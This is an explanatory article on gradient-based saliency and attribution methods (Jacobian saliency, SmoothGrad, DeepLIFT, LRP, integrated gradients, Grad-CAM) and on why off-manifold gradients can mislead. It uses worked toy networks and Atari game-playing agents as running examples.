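# Do gradient-based saliency maps show what a deep network uses? Off-manifold gradients and the evidence from Atari agents

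## What is a saliency map, and what would make one faithful?

A saliency map is a picture that scores each part of a neural network's input by how much it mattered to one of the network's outputs. Researchers also call the scores an attribution. For a network that labels photographs, the map usually has the same shape as the photograph, with bright spots where the scores are high. If the label is "dog" and the bright spots cover the dog, a viewer will tend to think the network recognised the dog rather than, say, the lawn behind it. People use these maps because the network itself is hard to read. It may hold millions of learned numbers, called weights or parameters, with nothing to indicate what each one does.

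Many common saliency maps come from gradients, which are quick to compute and have an exact mathematical meaning. Researchers disagree about whether that meaning matches what viewers think the maps show, and much of the evidence comes from agents that play old Atari video games.

### From pixels to scores to a map

A computer stores a grey image as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A trained network is a fixed function that turns this list into one or more scores. An image classifier outputs one score for each class. The raw scores, before the network converts them into probabilities, are called logits.

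The derivative of a score with respect to one pixel is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter and every other pixel stays fixed. If the rate is 2, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. The gradient is the list of these rates, one per pixel. For a network with several outputs, the rates form a table called the Jacobian, which is why the Atari literature calls the plain gradient map "Jacobian saliency".

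Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this idea to large image classifiers. They began with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight measures how important its pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the gradient gives the weights of that function. Their map displays the absolute value of each weight at its pixel's position. Large values mark the pixels where a small change moves the score most. A single backward pass computes the whole gradient, so the map takes little more computation than the prediction. Other gradient-based methods, such as SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT, average or modify the same calculation.

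The linear approximation is accurate only for inputs close to the original image. How close they must be depends on the network and can't be determined from the map.

### How an Atari agent works

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and adjusts its weights to collect more of them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the usual definitions of several recurring quantities. The policy assigns a probability to each action in a given state. The value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action first and then follows its policy. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state.

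The standard input comes from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues converted each colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels to grey, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84, and stacked the last four frames, which makes 28,224 numbers. Stacking lets the network infer motion (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), since a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. The network has no access to the emulator's internal record of the game, such as the ball's coordinates, so any effect the ball has on its outputs must come through the pixels.

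Their agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), outputs a Q-value for each available action, of which there are between 4 and 18 depending on the game. Training moves the Q-value of the action taken towards the sum of the reward that followed and a discounted estimate of the best Q-value at the next step. The reward is +1 for any gain in game score and −1 for any loss.

An actor-critic agent has two outputs on top of shared layers, a policy (the actor) and an estimate of the state's value (the critic). *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced one such agent, A3C. Training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic's estimate and less likely when it turns out worse. It also corrects the critic's estimate.

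An agent has several outputs, and each has its own saliency map. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) drew two maps for every frame, blue for the actor and red for the critic, and found that they generally highlighted very different regions. The claim "the network uses the ball" is therefore incomplete unless we say which output we mean. Unlike DQN, their agents took one frame at a time and carried a memory forward, so a map of the current frame leaves out whatever the memory contributes.

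### Realistic frames and the directions around them

A grey frame of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 brightness values, so it is a point in a space with 7,056 dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like television static, and Pong can produce only a tiny fraction of them. If we ignore the scoreboard, four numbers determine the picture: the heights of the two paddles and the horizontal and vertical position of the ball.

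The data manifold is the thin, curved set of realistic inputs inside the space of all possible pixel arrays. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay et al., 2022) describes its geometry. At any realistic image, the tangent directions are the small changes that keep the image close to the manifold. Normal directions are at right angles to these, and moving along one takes the image away from the realistic set.

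When the ball in a frame of Pong moves slightly to the right, the pixels at its leading edge brighten, those at its trailing edge darken by a matching amount, and the rest of the screen stays the same. The result is another frame of Pong, so this is a tangent change. Adding faint grey speckle to the black background of the original frame is an almost entirely normal change, because no state of the game produces speckle. Each pixel may change by less than the eye can detect, but the resulting frame is still an off-manifold input, meaning one unlike any that the game can generate.

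A random direction in a space of d dimensions lies almost entirely outside any given set of k dimensions when k is much smaller than d, because on average only about √(k/d) of its length falls inside them. For one set of digit images that Bordt and colleagues built, with k = 10 and d = 1,024, the fraction is about 0.1. For Pong, with four coordinates and 7,056 pixels, the formula gives roughly 0.024.

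A smooth manifold approximates the frames of Pong, which are really separate points because the emulator places the ball only at whole-pixel positions. Nobody knows the exact manifold for photographs, so Bordt and colleagues estimated it with a second network trained to compress and reconstruct images.

The distinction matters because training exposes a network only to realistic inputs. Training rewards the right response to a moved ball, but the score's response to speckle is largely a by-product. The gradient reflects the score's sensitivity to both kinds of change, and Greydanus and colleagues argued that following it tends to move the input off the manifold.

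### Four meanings of "the network uses this pixel"

Someone who points to a bright patch on a Pong saliency map and says "the network uses this" could mean at least four things.

The gradient measures *sensitivity*, which is how much the output would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call this local attribution in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They contrast it with global attribution, which measures *contribution*, or how much of the score is due to the pixel compared with a reference input that stands for "nothing there". Their example is a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, whatever the person has invested. But if the person puts 10,000 into the first and 500 into the second,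 the first contributes 10,500 and the second only 5,000 compared with investing nothing, so the first contributes more despite its lower sensitivity.

An input's contribution always depends on the reference it is measured from. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. The Integrated Gradients method splits the credit evenly if both inputs are 0 in the reference, but gives all the credit to the second input if the first is already 1 in the reference and the second is 0. Neither answer is wrong, because they measure the change from different starting points.

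Another test is *removal*, which counts a pixel as used if the output changes once the pixel's information is gone. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small region of the frame and measure how far the agent's outputs shift. If the region holds the Pong ball, the blur makes the ball's location less certain. It is hard to delete information without adding any. A grey square pasted over part of an image hides what was there, but it also introduces a colour and four edges that the network may respond to.

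The last meaning concerns the *world behind the pixels*. In a game, the game state determines the pixels, and the pixels determine the network's outputs. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) points out that saliency methods intervene in the middle of this chain. They alter pixels without changing the game state, which the paper calls a distortion. The alternative is a game-state intervention, in which an experimenter moves the ball inside the game, lets the game draw the new frame, and sees what the network does. A viewer who says that the agent "uses the ball" usually means something of this sort, because the ball is an object in the game and the viewer expects the agent to respond to where it goes.

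A toy network shows how much the four can differ. Sarpong and Commey use the function 1 − e^(−5x) to show that a gradient can miss an important input. Let x be the total brightness of the playing field, and let the ball be a single pixel of brightness 1 on a black screen (brightness 0) with no paddles. A network that computes this function is then a crude ball detector, scoring 0 on an empty screen and about 0.993 when the ball is there. Does it use the ball's pixel?

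| Meaning | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | the pixel's brightness, by a tiny amount | a rate of 0.034 per unit of brightness |
| Contribution | nothing; the score is compared with that of an all-black screen | 0.993 |
| Removal | the pixel becomes mid-grey (0.5) | the score falls by 0.075 |
| World | the game moves the ball elsewhere on the screen | the score stays the same |

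All of these are correct, for the same function and the same frame. The sensitivity is low because the score has saturated, meaning it is so close to its ceiling that a small change in brightness hardly affects it. The sensitivity is also the same at every black pixel as at the ball, so a Jacobian map of this detector would be uniform and would not show the ball. The removal figure depends heavily on the filler. Painting the pixel black would lower the score by the full 0.993, while a simple blur, which spreads the brightness over neighbouring pixels without changing the total, would leave the score unchanged. Even the game-state result needs a qualification, since deleting the ball from the game would lower the score to 0. The detector depends on whether there is a ball but not on where it is, and no single number at a single pixel can show that.

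Calling a map faithful therefore means little unless we state what it should be faithful to. Sarpong and Commey make a similar point about the whole field, citing a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is surely error or noise, but we have no reason to expect methods that compute different quantities to agree.

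### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the network's output depends on (in one of the four senses above), whether or not it looks sensible to a viewer.

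If the network recognises dogs by the lawns they tend to stand on, a map that highlights the dog in the earlier photograph would look right but misrepresent what the network uses. It would be more useful for the map to highlight the grass, because that would expose the fault, even though the map would look broken.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. If people already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation, so they can only assess whether it fits their expectations. Checking whether people perform better with the explanation than without it does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words and would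 make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

The same confusion can also lead people to underrate a map. Greydanus and colleagues complain that Jacobian maps of Atari agents are of poor quality and hard for people to interpret, yet they grant that the derivative is a mathematical definition of saliency. A correctly computed gradient is by definition a faithful account of sensitivity, however speckled it looks. An objection to it must therefore be either that people cannot read it, which concerns plausibility, or that sensitivity is the wrong thing to measure when the viewer wants to know about the game or the effect of removing part of the input. The worry about off-manifold inputs is an objection of the second kind.

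Faithfulness also comes in degrees. A map reduces a complicated function to one number per pixel, so it must lose information, and a critic can nearly always find an input on which it misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or over a particular range of inputs. For an Atari agent, that range might be ordinary play, excluding positions the agent rarely reaches. Measuring the degree of faithfulness is still difficult. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers have to rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary between models and tasks.

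## How do Jacobian saliency, SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and LRP produce a map?

Each of these methods starts from one output of a trained network and works backwards, layer by layer, to assign a number to every pixel, without changing the weights. The methods differ in the quantity they pass back and, most of all, in how they handle it at the network's nonlinear units.

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. Most image networks then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into 0. A network with two inputs and a single ReLU is enough to tell the methods apart:

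f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a network with two inputs to show how gradients can fail. The inputs, x₁ and x₂, are the brightness of two pixels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The score equals x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1, and it stays at 1 for any larger sum.

We want to explain the score at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The sum inside the ReLU is z = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the ReLU's output h is 0 and f = 1. The score has saturated, like that of the ball detector in the previous section, but here it is completely flat. Blacking out either pixel alone doesn't lower the score, because the other is enough to keep it at 1. The score falls to 0 only if both are blacked out.

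### Jacobian saliency

The chain rule gives the gradient for each pixel. We multiply the rates of change of the steps along each route from the pixel to the output, then add the products over all routes. Backpropagation does this for all pixels in a single pass from the output back to the input. At a weighted sum, the gradient passed back to each input is multiplied by that input's weight. A ReLU passes the gradient back unchanged if its input was positive and blocks it if its input was negative, because a small change in a negative input leaves the output at 0.

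Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the raw score of a class rather than its probability, because a probability can also rise when other classes' scores fall. A colour image gives three derivatives per pixel, and they kept the one with the largest magnitude. Each map they printed is an average over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph, so it is probably a little smoother than a map from a single gradient.

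In the example, the rate from h to f is −1, the rate from z to h is 0 because z is negative and the ReLU is off, and the rate from each pixel to z is −1. The product is (−1) × 0 × (−1) = 0 for both pixels, so the map is blank. Zero is the correct sensitivity, but it does not explain why the score is 1 rather than 0.

Jacobian saliency runs the network on the real input and on nothing else.

A map also depends on how the programmer turns the numbers into a picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that a few pixels tend to have far larger gradients than the rest, and that a map can look almost entirely black unless the programmer caps the values, for example at the 99th percentile. The programmer also chooses whether to keep the sign. A white ball on a dark background gives a positive gradient for "ball" and a dark ball on a bright background gives a negative one,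 which may be why absolute values produced clearer pictures for photographs. The sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in the dataset the paper used. Objects in Atari games mostly keep their colours too, so taking absolute values, as is usual, may discard useful information there.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad to reduce the speckle in gradient maps. They suspected that much of it comes from derivatives that fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. To test this, they moved one image a very short distance in a random direction. The first and last images looked identical, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives with respect to a single pixel changed a great deal, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. If the gradient is this unstable, its average over nearby images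 might be more meaningful than its value at one point.

SmoothGrad approximates that average. It makes n copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of every copy, computes an ordinary gradient for each, and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × the sum of ∇f(x + noise) over the n copies

Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, though the best level varied from image to image. They chose these figures by eye because they had no ground truth, and they grant that the original speckle might accurately reflect what the network does.

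SmoothGrad averages the network's true gradients at many noisy copies of the input, computing each with an ordinary backward pass. As the number of copies grows, the average converges to the exact gradient of a different function, the network's score averaged over noisy versions of its input. SmoothGrad therefore measures sensitivity over a neighbourhood of the input rather than at a single point.

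In the example, the gradient is 1 for both pixels when x₁ + x₂ is below 1, and 0 for both when it is above. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The sum of the two noisy pixels then has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71. The sum is below 1 when it falls at least 1.41 standard deviations below its mean, which has a probability of about 0.08. So SmoothGrad gives each pixel about 0.08. Of 50 noisy copies, roughly four would have a nonzero gradient.

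That test favours SmoothGrad, because a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 is a noise level of 50 per cent. Smilkov and colleagues recommend 20 per cent, at which the same calculation gives about 0.0002 and the map is practically blank. SmoothGrad can steady a fluctuating gradient, but it helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to move the input onto the sloping part of the function.

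SmoothGrad also evaluates the network on n noisy copies of the real input. These are off-manifold, like the speckled frame of Pong described earlier, and some are not valid images. In the example, about half of the noisy values for each pixel are brighter than white, and fewer than a quarter of the copies keep both pixels between 0 and 1. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range samples, and puts the proportion at up to 12.6 per cent.

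### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) with saturation in mind. The user chooses a reference input, the network runs once on it and once on the real input, and DeepLIFT records the difference at every unit, written Δ. It then divides the difference in the output among the inputs so that the shares add up exactly:

C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ = Δf

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. They compute the shares using multipliers. The multiplier from an input to the next unit is the input's contribution to that unit divided by the input's difference from the reference. It is a slope, like a derivative, but over a finite change instead of an infinitesimal one. Multipliers follow a chain rule of the same form as the one for gradients, so a single backward pass can combine them.

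DeepLIFT computes multipliers with two rules. Under the Linear rule, the multiplier for each input to a weighted sum is that input's weight. Under the Rescale rule, the multiplier across a nonlinear unit with input z and output h is Δh/Δz. When Δz is close to 0, this division becomes unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative instead.

With a black reference, x₁ = x₂ = 0, the example gives these values:

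| | Reference | Real input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z, the sum inside the ReLU | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h, the ReLU's output | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| f, the score | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier across the ReLU is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. Multiplying along the path from the output to each pixel gives (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Each pixel differs from the reference by 1, so it contributes 0.5, and the two contributions add up to the full rise of 1 in the score. These contributions hold only relative to a black reference. If the reference had one white pixel and one black pixel, its score would also be 1, the same as the input's, so there would be no change to attribute to the pixels.

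DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in attribution. For a single ReLU that outputs max(0, x − 10), the gradient is 0 just below x = 10 and 1 just above it, so gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10 while the output barely changes. DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 assigns x exactly the output's small increase. Shrikumar and colleagues saw this effect in networks trained to find short patterns in simulated DNA, where gradient times input could give weak matches unduly high scores.

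Integrated gradients, a method described below that handles both saturation and jumps, did about as well on handwritten digits as the gradient multiplied by the input. Shrikumar and colleagues took this as a sign that neither problem is common in that dataset. The earlier example shows that these problems can occur, but how often they do depends on the network and the data.

The user chooses the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues used a black image for digits, because their background is black, and for DNA they used either the average frequency of each letter or shuffled versions of the real sequence. DeepLIFT evaluates the network on only two inputs, the real one and the reference, but the reference need not be realistic. For example, an all-black screen is not a position in Pong, because it has no paddles.

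The Rescale rule can give one input all the credit when the output depends on two. For example, if a network computes the smaller of two numbers and both references are 0, the smaller number gets all the credit. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately and splits the credit evenly in this case. From here on, "DeepLIFT" means the Rescale version, which Ancona and colleagues analysed.

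### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the score itself. They treat it as a quantity called relevance and pass it down through the network, with each unit dividing what it receives among the units that feed it. The guiding constraint is conservation, which requires the relevance in every layer to add up to the same total:

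f(x) = … = sum of relevance in layer 2 = sum of relevance in layer 1

Whether a map is meaningful depends on the rule for dividing the score among the pixels, not just on conserving the total. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that a rule could spread the score evenly over all the pixels, or give all of it to the first pixel, and still conserve the total.

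The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input supplied. If unit i has activation xᵢ and feeds unit j through the weight wᵢⱼ, it supplies zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. Let zⱼ be the sum of everything supplied to unit j, including its bias. Unit i then receives this share of the relevance Rⱼ:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

The bias also receives a share of the relevance, bⱼ/zⱼ, which never reaches the pixels, so relevance is only approximately conserved in a network with biases. Bach and colleagues mention that this share can be redistributed to the inputs if necessary.

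A second difficulty is that the shares become very large when positive and negative supplies nearly cancel. If two inputs supply 10 and −9.99, then zⱼ is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 splits into 1,000 and −999. The epsilon rule, or ε-LRP, limits this by moving the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε. With ε = 0.1, the shares become about 91 and −91. However, ε also absorbs some of the relevance, about nine-tenths of it in this case.

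In the example, the output unit has a bias of 1 and receives −1 × h from the ReLU. Since h = 0, the ReLU's share of the relevance is 0/1 × 1 = 0, and the bias gets the entire score. The ReLU has no relevance to pass back, so ε-LRP gives both pixels 0. This is a fair description of the network's state for this input, because the ReLU is off and the 1 at the output does come from the bias. But it doesn't show that the ReLU is off because the two pixels are bright.

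The LRP map depends on how we treat the bias. Suppose we split its share equally among the inputs. The ReLU then receives a relevance of 1. Each pixel contributed −1 to the total z = −1, so each gets a relevance of 1, and the ReLU's own bias gets −1. Splitting that −1 equally between the pixels leaves each with 0.5, the same as DeepLIFT. If the biases keep their shares instead, the map is blank, yet either result could be reported as an "LRP map" of this network.

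The z-plus rule ignores negative supplies altogether. It divides relevance only among the inputs that pushed the unit up:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ⁺ / sum of all positive supplies to unit j) × Rⱼ

If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit with no bias and a relevance of 2, the basic rule assigns them 3 and −1, while z-plus assigns them 2 and 0. Bach and colleagues had already proposed a more general rule with adjustable weights for positive and negative contributions, of which z-plus is a special case. Montavon and colleagues derived z-plus from a Taylor expansion, a linear approximation around a chosen point. For each unit, they chose a nearby point where its relevance would be zero, between the actual inputs and the same inputs with all the positively weighted ones set to zero. This point differs from unit to unit, so the map is not based on a single reference image.

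For non-negative inputs and non-positive biases, the derivation guarantees a map that conserves the score and has no negative values. The example breaks the second condition because both of its biases are +1. The ReLU's only connection to the output has a negative weight, so z-plus passes nothing back if the bias keeps its share, and leads to 0/0 if we exclude the bias.

A map without negative values also cannot show evidence against a decision. Ancona and colleagues found such evidence in the inputs for their tasks. Some rules that discard negative contributions produce maps that hardly depend on the network's later layers.

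LRP evaluates the network only on the real input, which Bach and colleagues saw as an advantage. They also considered expanding the score around an image on the boundary between two classes, which one could find on the straight line from the real image to its nearest neighbour in another class. They rejected this for neural networks partly because the line would probably leave the data manifold.

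### Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, one of three further methods that appear often in later experiments. The method averages the true gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's total change. The results add up to the difference between the network's scores for the two inputs, as in DeepLIFT. In the example, both pixels brighten together from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each pixel gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In practice, 20 to 300 steps bring the total to within 5 per cent of the correct value. Each step runs the network on an artificial input, which is a dimmed copy of the real image when the reference is black.

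Guided backpropagation comes from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) and changes how the signal passes back through a ReLU. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as a combination of two earlier approaches. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal if the ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass, and the deconvolutional network blocks it if the returning signal is negative. Guided backpropagation blocks it in either case. The maps are very sharp, but they are no longer gradients of the score, and they can miss pixels that lower it. Smilkov and colleagues also found that the method tends to fail on images with uniform backgrounds, which many Atari games have. Guided backpropagation evaluates only the real input, and it gives 0 for both pixels in the example.

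*Grad-CAM* (2016) uses true gradients but stops them at the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids that each respond to some feature. It averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight, sums the weighted grids, and keeps the positive part. The resulting coarse map must be enlarged to cover the image. In the 2013 deep Q-network, that layer's grids measure 9 by 9 and neighbouring cells lie eight pixels apart on the frame, so Grad-CAM can only roughly locate something as small as a ball. It needs no input besides the real one. Grad-CAM does not apply to the two-pixel example, which has no convolutional layer.

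### When do the methods agree?

Ancona and colleagues showed that the gradient, DeepLIFT and LRP share one calculation. All three multiply weights and factors along every route from a pixel to the output, then add up the results. They differ in the factor they use at each nonlinear unit. Guided backpropagation works the same way, but its factor also depends on the signal being passed back. In the table below, z⁰ is the unit's input when the network runs on the reference.

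| Method | Factor at a ReLU with input z | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 if z is positive, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 if z and the returning signal are both positive, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| ε-LRP | ReLU(z) / z | 0 / (−1) = 0 |
| DeepLIFT | (ReLU(z) − ReLU(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | (0 − 1) / (−1 − 1) = 0.5 |

Jacobian saliency, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM all use the factor in the first row, so they are built from true gradients. The other three methods alter the backward pass. ε-LRP then multiplies the result at each pixel by that pixel's value, and DeepLIFT multiplies it by the pixel's difference from the reference.

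The best-known equivalence follows from the table. For a ReLU, the ratio ReLU(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is the derivative. So if a network's only nonlinear units are ReLUs and ε is small enough to ignore, ε-LRP equals the gradient multiplied by the input. This assumes that each bias keeps its share of the relevance. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence only for networks without biases, where that assumption isn't needed.

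The equivalence fails for other nonlinear units, sometimes badly. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 for inputs near 0, so at z = 0.01 the ratio of output to input is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP did not produce meaningful maps for networks built from such units.

They also proved that ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero reference if the network has no biases and every nonlinear unit outputs 0 for an input of 0. The example meets the second condition but has biases, so the two methods gave 0 and 0.5. In most of their experiments, DeepLIFT closely approximated integrated gradients and ran faster. The two methods disagreed in recurrent networks whose units multiply signals together, as the gates in some memory units do, so DeepLIFT maps of a game-playing agent with a gated memory need extra care. In a linear model, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and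 the gradient multiplied by the input give the same result.

Sundararajan and colleagues object to altered backward passes on principle. They hold that two networks with the same output for every possible input should receive the same attributions, a requirement they call implementation invariance. True gradients meet it because they depend only on the function. We can test the altered methods by rewiring the example as

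f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This network gives the same score as the original for every input. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, guided backpropagation gives 1 for each pixel instead of 0, because it blocks the negative signal at the ReLU and keeps the direct connections. The z-plus rule gives 0.5 for each pixel, whereas for the original network it gave 0 if the bias kept its share. ε-LRP still gives 0, as it must when it equals the gradient multiplied by the input. DeepLIFT still gives 0.5, but Sundararajan and colleagues constructed another pair of equivalent networks for which its attributions differ.

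How serious this is depends on what the map is for. Someone who wants to know how a particular network arrives at its score might accept that different wiring deserves a different map, but this isn't acceptable if the map is meant to show how the score depends on the pixels, since that dependence is identical in the two networks. Requiring invariance also doesn't narrow the choice to one method. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method to satisfy certain axioms. It then proves the method's uniqueness under different sets of axioms, within a defined class of methods.

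Multiplying by the input raises a more practical concern. Smilkov and colleagues observe that it makes maps look sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. A pixel with the value 0 always scores 0, so the map could never highlight a black ball on a white background. The same is true of the LRP rules described here, and of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients with a black reference.

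In a game with a black background, such as Breakout or Space Invaders, a method that multiplies by the input must put all of the attribution on the visible objects if the network receives black as 0, even if the weights are random. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose LRP as their main method for Atari agents partly because its maps are sharp and focus strongly on objects. They repeated their key results with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method. This check is useful because plain gradients and SmoothGrad don't multiply by the input, so both can highlight an empty part of the screen.

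## Why can a gradient mislead when it points away from real data?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on realistic inputs. That error doesn't depend on the network's outputs for other inputs, so two networks that agree on every realistic input have the same training and test error, however much they differ on other inputs.

A gradient does depend on those other inputs, at least in part. At a realistic input we can split it into a tangent part and a normal part. Suppose a curve of realistic inputs x(t) passes through the input. The chain rule gives the rate at which the score changes along the curve:

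d/dt f(x(t)) = ∇f · x′(t)

The left-hand side involves only the scores of realistic inputs, so if two networks agree on those inputs, their gradients must have the same tangent part. No curve of realistic inputs runs in a normal direction, so the data don't constrain the normal part. In the smooth approximation of Pong, the data determine 4 components of the gradient and leave the other 7,052 unconstrained.

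Strictly, the data determine even less about the gradient, because real frames of Pong are separate points. They determine how much the score should change when the ball moves by a whole pixel, but not the slope of the score at the frame before or after the move.

### Two functions that agree on a line

Suppose two pixels always have the same brightness, so that all the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂. Compare these functions:

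f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)

The bracket in g is zero for all the data, so f and g give the same output on every data point, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (11, −10). A Jacobian map of f shows only the first pixel, while a map of g shows both at nearly equal strength.

We find the tangent part of each gradient by projecting it onto the line, which here means replacing both components with their average. The average is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for f and (11 − 10)/2 = 0.5 for g, so both gradients project to (0.5, 0.5). The normal part is the remainder, which is (0.5, −0.5) for f and (10.5, −10.5) for g. The function x₂ also fits the data, and its gradient is (0, 1), so we couldn't determine which pixel the network reads from data on the line, however much we had.

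The data do not determine the normal part of the gradient, but it need not be large, since its size depends on the starting weights and the training procedure. Suppose we train a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on this data by gradient descent. Because x₁ = x₂ in every example, each step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. If the weights start at (0.3, −0.2), they end at (0.75, 0.25). If they start at zero, they end at (0.5, 0.5), and the gradient has no normal part. Reaching g would take a starting difference of 21.

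### The pixel that is always black

The same thing happens to a pixel that is black in every training image, such as one at the edge of a handwritten-digit image. In a fully connected first layer, every unit has its own weight for every pixel. The training signal for a weight is the error passed back to its unit multiplied by the pixel's value. If black is stored as 0, the signal is always 0, and the weight keeps its initial random value.

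The gradient for that pixel adds up these random weights over all the active units, each multiplied by a factor from the later layers. Training sets those factors, but the weights contain no information about the pixel. A Jacobian map will therefore show random speckle where the image is always black, and a viewer might conclude that the network uses the background. Methods that multiply by the input avoid this error.

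Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a general version. They considered a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, of which k are active for a given input. The inputs have d dimensions, and the data leave ℓ of them unused. Only the first layer is trained. With high probability, the normal part of the gradient then has a length of at least

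√(kℓ / 2md)

If images of 784 pixels lie in a flat subspace of 153 dimensions, enough to hold 95 per cent of the variance of the MNIST digits, and half the units are active, the bound is about 0.45. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) estimates that the average slope between two realistic inputs is of order 1/√d, or about 0.04 for 784 pixels. The comparison ignores constants, but it suggests that the normal part can easily dominate the gradient.

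They also proved, in the same simplified setting, that two networks trained on the same data from different random starts have almost unrelated normal gradients at the same input. The cosine similarity between them is at most of order 1/√ℓ, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Their practical test used a classifier of film reviews. In one negative review, the ten words with the largest gradients were mostly neutral. A second list, chosen for modest gradients that agreed across several networks, included "poor story" and "impossible plot". The second list is more plausible, but it may not describe the original classifier more faithfully.

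The effect depends on how the network was trained. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including weights that the training data doesn't otherwise change. If each step removes 0.01 per cent, less than 1 per cent of such a weight's starting value remains after 50,000 steps. Smaller starting weights also reduce the effect. When Melamed and colleagues reduced the initial first-layer weights of a three-layer network, it took larger perturbations off the data subspace to change the network's answer, while perturbations within the subspace worked almost as well as before.

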